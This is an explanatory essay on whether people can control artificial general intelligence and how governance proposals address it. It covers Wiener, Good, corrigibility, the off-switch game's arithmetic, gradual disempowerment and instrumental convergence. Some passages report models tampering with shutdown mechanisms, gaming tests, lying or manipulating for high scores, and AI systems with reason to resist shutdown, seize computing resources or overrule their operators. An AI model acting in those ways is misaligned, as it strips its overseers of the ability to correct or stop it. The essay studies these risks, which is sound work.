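# Controlling artificial general intelligence: the long-term governance question and near-term AI regulation

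## What the control question asks and where it came from

The control problem for artificial general intelligence is whether people can keep directing, correcting and stopping an AI system that is more capable than they are. Mathematicians raised the question in the 1950s, when no machine was capable enough to make it a practical concern. For about sixty years, the people who discussed it were mostly mathematicians and a small number of philosophers and computer scientists.

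The control question has since become a matter of company policy and legislation. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published a sequel to his September essay asking for slower AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A few hours later the heads of OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Governments, meanwhile, have been writing laws for the AI that people already use, and it is unclear how far those laws apply to artificial general intelligence, which may not exist yet.

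### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does nothing else. A system would qualify if it could prepare a company's accounts, check a bridge design and learn an unfamiliar trade from its manuals within a week. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the early literature, stress that an AGI would cope with domains that were new to it. They also concede that the boundary between narrow and general AI may not be clear, which would make it harder to write laws about AGI.

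Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Its lead might resemble the one chess programs have over human players, but extend to biology, contract law and persuasion as well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs or field mice. Nobody has a scale for measuring such a gap, and Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that most writers on the subject never define intelligence exactly.

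Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. A model might write the next model's training code, choose its data and run the experiments. The next model would be better at research, so it would finish the following round sooner. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that humans take no part in the loop in the full form that worries Amodei.

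Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the effect of automation on the speed of development can seem modest for a long time, because most of the acceleration comes at the end. If the machines' part of the work takes no time, the speed depends only on how much of the work still needs people. Cutting the human share from 100% to 50% then doubles the speed, and cutting it from 50% to 1% multiplies it by fifty. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the last figure as ninety-nine, but the arithmetic gives fifty, and the correction doesn't change their conclusion.

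A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Google's Gemini 4 models were examples in late 2026. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed about 10^16 operations a second, so it would have performed roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of running without interruption. Rule-makers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities only show afterwards. It is an imperfect proxy for capability, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they do.

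Regulation means binding rules. Governance is broader and includes all the institutions and norms that steer a technology, such as law, company policy, technical standards, research funding and professional custom. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help improve its successors, which is governance without regulation. If Congress made such a wait compulsory, as Amodei wants, it would be both.

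### From Wiener to OpenAI

The fear that machines might take over is older than the computer. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler wanted people to declare war on machines while they could still win. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers soon after they appeared, and at some stage "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, records Turing's remark.

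Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), explained how the worry could come true. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a draughts (checkers) program that scored each possible move by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. It periodically reviewed past games and shifted the weights towards those that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it, though it stayed clumsy in the endgame.

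A programmer who loses to his machine at draughts can still turn it off, but Wiener argued that he might not know when to. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operator, as long as it acts faster than he can follow. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

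Wiener concluded that because people may be unable to interfere in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Much of the later literature comments on that sentence. He also claimed that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, but he supported this only with an analogy to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs.

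The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of machines that design machines. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposes building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it works and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then advance explosively. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. This is a very early proposal for international control, though only two sentences long.

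*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The difficulty lies in meeting that condition, and Good did not say how to do so.

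Two books brought the question to a wide readership. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a book-length argument about it. Two of its main premises are that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and preserve itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell returned to Wiener's point about purposes. He proposed that instead of giving machines fixed objectives, designers make them stay uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction.

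OpenAI, which was trying to build such systems, then took up the question publicly in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the statement, which described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a single project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. They also wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. They said nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

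They wanted no licences or audits for AI below the threshold, because they considered the risks of 2023's AI comparable to those of other internet technologies. So from the start, the proposal treated long-term governance separately from the regulation of existing AI. This separation suited a company with existing AI to sell, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't show that it is wrong.

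### What the early literature proposed, and what it ruled out

The same post took only a few lines to dismiss the option of not building superintelligence, on the grounds that the rewards were too great, the cost was falling every year, and stopping would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy had examined that option in more detail, along with the other responses they could find in the literature. They began with what society might do, then covered ways of confining an AGI and designing its goals.

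It might do nothing. They thought this would be reasonable for someone confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that no useful work can start yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter (a view that a couple of authors had defended). They found none of these reasons convincing. People consider asteroid defence worth studying at odds of about 0.1% a century, and AGI within a century seemed much more likely than that.

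Another idea was to absorb AGIs into human society. The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans need not share values with AGIs as long as both have an interest in upholding the same laws, especially property law. Humans could then retire and live on their savings. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied by comparing humans to Britain's working horses, whose population peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Horses could still have been employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would no longer have covered their feed. An AGI that gained little from trading with people might likewise prefer to replace them. Ultimately, only other AGIs could enforce the law against such AGIs, so the plan depends on having safe AGI, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

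The two authors saw slightly more promise in proposals to enhance human minds. The most ambitious was to copy human brains into computers, where they might keep pace with machines. The authors thought this could buy time but expected AGIs to outperform the copies eventually.

They were torn on regulation. The proposals included review boards like those that vet medical research, a US federal board with power to forbid dangerous projects, and a treaty under which states would regulate or suspend research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. All of these faced obstacles. A single state outside the agreement could defeat it, a lead in AGI would be worth cheating for, and no clear line separates AGI from the rest of AI. They also thought mass surveillance was unlikely to win political support if AGI risk was the only reason for it. They were still "generally supportive of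 regulation", because an arms race seemed to them among the worst things that could happen.

They did reject relinquishment, meaning giving up the research that leads to AGI. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had permanently abandoned, and saw no theoretical reason to expect AGI to be the first.

Some of these judgements look weaker now than when Sotala and Yampolskiy first released the survey in 2013. They relied on the claim that AGI needs far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and so would be hard to detect. Frontier models have turned out to need enormous amounts of hardware, and OpenAI has said an inspectorate could track compute and energy use. The case against relinquishment was also about giving up a whole technology permanently. A ban on superintelligence alone, such as the one now proposed in the United States, would leave most AI in place. The lack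 of precedent is therefore a weaker objection to such a ban, though the difficulty of deciding where to draw the line is still as strong an objection as before.

### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the routine work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's Claude models wrote over 80% of its merged code in May, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, repeated the figure on 30 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. These are the companies' own claims. Writing code is only part of research, and even if AI did 80% of the whole process instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to a factor of five. Amodei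 wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people, though he thought it might in the near future.

A few people maintain that AGI has already arrived, while other forecasts extend to the middle of the century and beyond. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. That test is stricter than the definition of AGI above, and the survey is three years old. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time remaining have fallen quickly in recent years, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

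It is hard to know how far to trust these predictions. Good was wrong about 1978, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that expertise helps much with such forecasts, because people who predict decades ahead get no prompt feedback to learn from. They thought it unjustified to be very sure that AGI was near, or that it was not. Governments and developers therefore have to make decisions without knowing when AGI might arrive. Could people control a system more capable than themselves? What have governments, companies and researchers proposed in case they could not, or in case nobody can tell? How do those proposals relate to existing AI laws?

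## What it would mean to control a more capable system

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of payroll, and the system does the job better than anyone on staff. The company could try to keep control in several ways, which differ in who makes the final decision and what can go wrong.

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. For example, an operator could run the system on a computer with no network connection and have a clerk, who has the final decision, make every payment by hand. Containment fails if the system gets around the barrier or persuades the clerk to make a payment she should refuse. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that such measures would be temporary at best against a superintelligence. There are also formal arguments about their limits.

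The company could instead connect the system to the bank but design it for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The payroll manager then has the final decision for as long as that disposition lasts, but it might weaken as the system learns. Corrigibility also doesn't help if the manager can't see that anything needs correcting, which was Wiener's worry about machines that outpace their operators.

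Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. It leaves open whether the system or a person makes each decision. An aligned payroll system might ask the manager about every payment or about none. A payroll system with slightly wrong goals may still pay everyone correctly for years, until an unusual event such as a merger exposes the error.

Under delegated authority, the system makes final decisions on the company's behalf, and nobody approves the payments. Someone can take this authority back, but that becomes difficult once nobody on the staff remembers how to run a payroll.

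Real designs can combine these arrangements, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires effective controllability, points out that a model may suit its users' preferences in ordinary use and still ignore a stop signal during a risky task. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that alignment with the developers' intentions is enough for control but not necessary, since safety measures might restrain an unaligned system. However, alignment is enough only if the developers' intentions include keeping the system correctable. Otherwise, a system meant to protect people would have a reason to refuse a shutdown order if it concluded that obeying would harm them.

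### One order under four kinds of control

Yampolskiy divides control into four kinds, according to how freely a system interprets what people tell it. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls onto the hard shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next service station. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it has concluded the passenger would benefit from a workout.

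Although each response up to the service station looks better than the last, the right one depends on why the passenger spoke, which the car may not know. If he has felt a wheel working loose, he needs the car to pull onto the hard shoulder, and driving fifteen miles to a service station could be fatal. If a lorry has overturned just ahead, he needs the car to stop immediately. A car that infers intentions may do best on ordinary days, but it does badly when it misreads the situation, which is when people most need it to follow orders. A car under delegated control would treat the same order only as advice.

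Literal obedience does not work either, because human language is ambiguous, orders can conflict, and no system could fully obey the order "Disobey me". Uuk and colleagues therefore set explicit and delegated control aside and define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. Requiring prediction seems too strict. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its owner can still close it and only needs to be able to tell when he should.

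Yampolskiy concludes that no kind of control is both safe and desirable. People may give foolish or malicious orders if they keep the final say, but giving it up leaves them at the system's mercy. His standard for safety is very strict because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human existence is at stake. Someone who sees value in reducing a risk that can't be removed need not accept his conclusion. His dilemma still shows that keeping the final decision and getting good results are separate aims.

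### Why corrigibility is hard to build

Corrigibility would leave the final decision with people even when a system was able to take it from them. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues, who set out the idea in 2015, wanted a system to obey a stop button, avoid deceiving its operators, preserve its safety measures and tend to repair them if they break. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower version requires the system to shut down when someone presses the button, and not to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the requirement depend on circumstances, because an immediate shutdown could be dangerous, for example in a car on a motorway. It also allows a system to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

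A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes several ways to counter this. Designers can adjust the rewards so that the system is indifferent to shutdown, but then it has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. They can also make it behave as if shutdown will never happen, or leave it uncertain about what people want so that an order to stop gives it useful information.

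It may be impossible to do all this with one reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues in every setting. The proof covers settings where the system can permanently raise its own reward to more than twice the normal maximum. A system that only maximises total reward has a strong reason to do that, whatever its operators want. The paper instead proposes separate objectives, ranked by priority.

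A superintelligence raises a further problem, because it would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three things that might keep it within them. It might value accepting them, but then corrigibility depends on alignment and can't serve as a backup for it. Its architecture might make escape impossible, though nobody has shown how to do this at that level of capability. Or it might work out for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile, though further reasoning could presumably lead it to stop accepting correction.

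According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano takes a more hopeful view. If training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility might become a stable state that the system tends to return to. The paper still counts making a system stably indifferent to being corrected as an unsolved design problem.

### The off-switch game

A simple mathematical model shows how uncertainty could give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering one action. The action is worth some amount U to a person. She knows whether it would be good for her, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's sole aim is her benefit. It moves first and has three choices:

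- act without asking, which in effect disables its off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a person who always judges rightly yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by keeping its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either way. The gain over the next best choice is the smaller of two quantities:

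E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

In the example these are 6 and 4. They measure what her decision adds compared with always switching off and with always acting.

People make mistakes, however. If she judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 10(0.6 − e)

Deferring is worth more than the 2 from acting only while e, the person's error rate, is below 0.4. The robot's chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot benefits from deferring only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

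A machine is harder to control if its judgement is better than its operator's. If a robot is 99% confident that its action is right, it gains by waiting for a person's approval only if that person errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Any adult might be as unfit to switch off a superintelligence as the toddler is to switch off the car.

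In the model, the robot is right to ignore a less reliable person because she benefits. But its choice depends on its confidence, which may have little to do with how often it is right. Suppose it believes the chance of a good result is 0.99 when the true chance is 0.6, and the person errs 5% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 and 5.5, so its overconfidence leads it to ignore the person when it should defer.

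Deferring to a human can be more attractive when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If the robot sees a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500, it does better on average by asking anyone who errs less than about a third of the time than by acting alone. This helps only if the robot recognises that the action could be disastrous. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the value lost this way grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between.

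### Criticisms of the model

The most serious criticism, made in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the result requires a machine that is already trying to serve a human's interests, and building one is itself a difficult open problem. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines the wider theory behind the game, in which a machine learns what people value by interacting with them. He shows that if the programmers wrongly specify what people might value, the machine can lose its reason to obey a shutdown order. He prefers a design whose safety depends on one small, verified component.

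Other criticisms concern the off-switch game's assumptions about the person and the setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect of human error by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice without them. The original game also treats the person's answer as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. The game also attaches no penalty to asking, though waiting ten minutes for a person's reply would greatly delay a machine that makes thousands of decisions a second.

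The model also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that would delete files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

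| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and consults her only about the newer code. Under the best arrangement, then, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

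Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone. A superintelligence might often be that side. When each side knows something the other doesn't, telling the person more sometimes makes the machine defer less. In the model, people can keep the decision if the machine tells them everything it has observed, but in practice they may not be able to take it all in.

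### An aligned system that nobody can overrule

Suppose developers built a superintelligence that wanted what people want and had better judgment than they do. In the off-switch game, it would ignore people's orders to stop, and they would be better off as a result. Would such a system be under control?

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines A's control of B as A's ability to influence B so as to bring about what A desires. By that definition, people might control the aligned superintelligence, since it responds to their wishes, but babies would also control their parents. Yampolskiy argues that babies are obviously not in control, even though they get far more capable beings to look after them, because control means having the final say. If control is a lasting ability to direct, correct or stop a system, he is right, and people do not control the aligned superintelligence.

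Being unable to correct a more capable system would matter even if the system seemed good to people. They might be wrong about its goals, and would then have no remedy. Values also change. Yampolskiy observes that a cloned person's values would begin to diverge from the original's as soon as the two had different experiences. A system aligned with the lawmakers of 1800 that no one could correct might still be defending slavery today.

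However, keeping a veto can also make outcomes worse. If the machine really is right 99% of the time and the people supervising it err 30% of the time, acting alone yields 9.8 per decision in the example above and deferring yields 6.9. People would give up 2.9 per decision for protection against a flaw in the machine's goals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the flaw is and how much harm it would do, and nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence.

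### Losing control suddenly or gradually

Uuk and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss, a system works against human oversight. Many accounts describe a sudden event, in which a system evades its safeguards and people soon find that they can't stop it, but a system could also undermine oversight over years. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or face competition, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues also use other researchers' scheme for classifying severe failures, which counts a failure as bounded if people can soon end it and as strict loss of control only if it persists.

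Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently without any system seizing it. In their account, economies and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need them. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so businesses depend on people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to care what people want.

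This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Some remedies would only replace one problem with another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. Aligning individual AI systems would not prevent the overall result, because it could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

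In this scenario, the off switches may all still work, but people would be unable to use them because doing so would also stop the food supply, the courts and the payroll. It is hard to say when handing over one more decision would become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, but they list where the tipping points are as a question for research.

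*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual loss of control for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress might stall if falling wages left too few customers to pay for it. Voters would also have years to object, unlike in a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about voters by arguing that economic power would shape politics and culture, and that countries which held back would fall behind. They may be right, but their answer depends on a judgement about how badly people would cooperate, which they support mainly with historical parallels. It seems fair to treat gradual loss of control as a serious possibility whose likelihood nobody knows.

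### Who would hold control

Human control of a superintelligence could mean control by everyone or by very few people. If a dozen people could direct, correct and stop it, humans would still control it, but billions of others would have no say.

Solving the technical problem would not determine who those people are. Anyone who can reach an off switch can use it, and a corrigible system accepts correction from whoever operates it. Uuk and colleagues call a system that pursues its developers' aims "developer-aligned", and those aims may differ from the public's. *Position* acknowledges that stronger control raises the question of who has authority to interrupt or override a system. Good's proposal to put his machine under the United Nations was an early attempt to answer it.

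Technical success in controlling AI could even make it easier for a few people to rule. Kulveit and colleagues point out that dictators have always needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a revolt. Reliably controlled AI would not refuse, and wouldn't build up a power base of its own, which they count among the reasons governments would want it. A ruler would need less cooperation from other people as control became more dependable. Yampolskiy believes advanced AI is uncontrollable, but is consoled that malicious people couldn't fully exploit it either.

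Designers could make a system refuse certain orders, such as an order to help with a coup. This would protect the public from the operators, but it would also move part of the final decision from people to the machine. If the designers chose the wrong orders to refuse, the operators might be unable to correct the mistake. Institutions could instead divide authority by requiring several officials or states to approve any major action and allowing any one of them to stop it. Misuse would then require several of them to conspire, but any one of them could threaten to shut down a system that everyone relied on.

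A small group might not keep control for long. Its members would probably have rivals, and the same competition Kulveit and colleagues describe would press them to leave more and more decisions to their machines.

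## The argument that a superintelligence would escape control

The question of who would hold control assumes that somebody could. Many researchers doubt it, and their argument has five premises:

1. People can build superintelligence, perhaps soon after AGI.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Most goals would give it a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources.
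4. People could not reliably detect the difference in goals, or correct it.
5. A single failure could be irreversible.

All five are needed to conclude that a superintelligence would permanently take control against people's wishes. If its goals were the intended ones, it would have no conflict with people. If its goals gave it no reason to resist, people could switch it off. If people could see the fault in time, they would repair it, and if they could recover from a failure, they would learn from it and try again.

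Other conclusions rest on fewer assumptions. A superintelligence that nobody can overrule is beyond human control even if it is aligned. Gradual loss of control requires only that AI does people's jobs more cheaply and that, after some point, people can't take those jobs back. The argument that governments should prepare requires only that the premises can't be ruled out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls loss of control, with human extinction as its likely result, the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. That conclusion requires every premise to be very probable.

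The conclusion of a long argument can be much less likely than any of its premises. If each of five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 33% chance. At 95% each, it has a 77% chance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) used a similar six-step argument to estimate about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Critics of this method reply that people who divide an argument into steps tend to doubt each one separately, even though a single fact, such as very fast progress, could make several of them true together. Both points seem right, so the product is most useful as a check on overconfidence.

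### Whether superintelligence is possible, and how soon

Few critics say that superintelligence is impossible. Brains are physical systems, and no known law limits intelligence to the human level. The current dispute is about speed. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote on social media that superintelligence "is arriving". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered that there was no risk of it and that the danger lay in the people who control the software. The news site Common Dreams reported both posts.

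The philosopher David Thorstad has made a much fuller case against a sudden leap. Rendall and colleagues, who take the leap seriously, list his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest opposing pieces. Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each round of recursive self-improvement is faster than the last.

The dispute is about how quickly AI research gets harder as AI improves, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that AI does all AI research, that doubling its capability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes a year. Progress then speeds up if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it requires more than twice as much. If each requires 1.5 times as much, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven, and any number of further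 doublings would fit within four years of the start. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slowing. One is that ideas become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Another reason is that one hard-to-remove bottleneck can hold back a whole process. A third is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad also argues that a claim as dramatic as the intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

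The chip figure weakens the argument less than it seems to. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so an 18-fold rise in researchers means each doubling took, on average, roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. In the simple model that gives acceleration, because the supply of AI researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty of further progress. The bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Experiments use computers, and new computers need factories, which take years to build however clever the designers are. A million AI researchers sharing the computers that a thousand had used might not get much more done.

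Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, argued that AI systems had achieved more in mathematics during October than the previous decade had (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He expects machine learning research to go the same way, though he grants that it is messier and depends more on computing power. He also said that Anthropic data examined by the nonprofit METR were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled within 6 to 12 months. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that this estimate already allows for diminishing returns and limited computing power.

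If that is right, the bottlenecks have not yet stopped AI from speeding up AI research. But one doubling of pace doesn't show that another will follow, because a process that later slows down could begin the same way. Christiano himself calls the evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and says that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

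Thorstad's argument is also compatible with a weaker form of the first premise, since slower progress could still produce a superintelligence, even if it took forty years. Slower progress would mainly weaken the later premises, because people would have more time to study systems slightly less capable than the dangerous ones and more small failures to learn from.

### Why its goals might be the wrong ones

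Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than programming them in as rules. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and developers score the results and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is a stand-in for what they want. A developer who wants working software may score a model by whether its code passes a set of tests, but the model can pass either by writing good code or by tampering with the tests.

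Even with a perfect score, a developer can't tell whether a model has learned to do the job well or to please whoever marks the work. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the marker can't be fooled. A cleverer model will not necessarily correct itself, because, as Bostrom argued, high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

The first kind of gap is common in current AI. Christiano argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He says that when developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

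Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such faults would survive until they became catastrophic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider the familiar story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to do it. They argue that a system that took orders so literally would fail at ordinary work long before anyone put it in charge of something important, and that companies have commercial reasons to withhold authority from products that haven't proved reliable. Language models have in fact turned out to be much better at interpreting what people mean than early writers on the subject expected.

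This answers the worry about misunderstanding. It does less about a system that understands what people want but aims at something else, because such a system might have an excellent record at ordinary work. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes a plan for that case. Developers would first make sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, then establish that it isn't faking good behaviour there. Next, they would study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could predict what it would do when rebellion was possible. Finally, they would give it instructions that rule rebellion out. Each step is an open research problem, but the plan at least shows that wrong goals are not inevitable.

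### Whether most goals give a reason to resist

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system would protect itself without being told to. His example was a robot built only to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that self-preservation, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources are useful for almost any final aim, so very different systems would pursue them. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence.

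If a system can bring about ten outcomes, one of which is its own shutdown, and its goal ranks them at random, shutdown will rank first only one time in ten. With a thousand outcomes, it will rank first one time in a thousand. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove more general results of this kind for a system that pursues its goal perfectly. These theorems describe what would usually happen if designers took no care, but real developers do not pick goals at random, and trained models do not pursue any goal perfectly.

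Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the premise that a superintelligence would try to escape control. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Evolution gave animals that drive because those without it left fewer descendants. AI did not evolve this way, so it would have the drive only if someone built it in.

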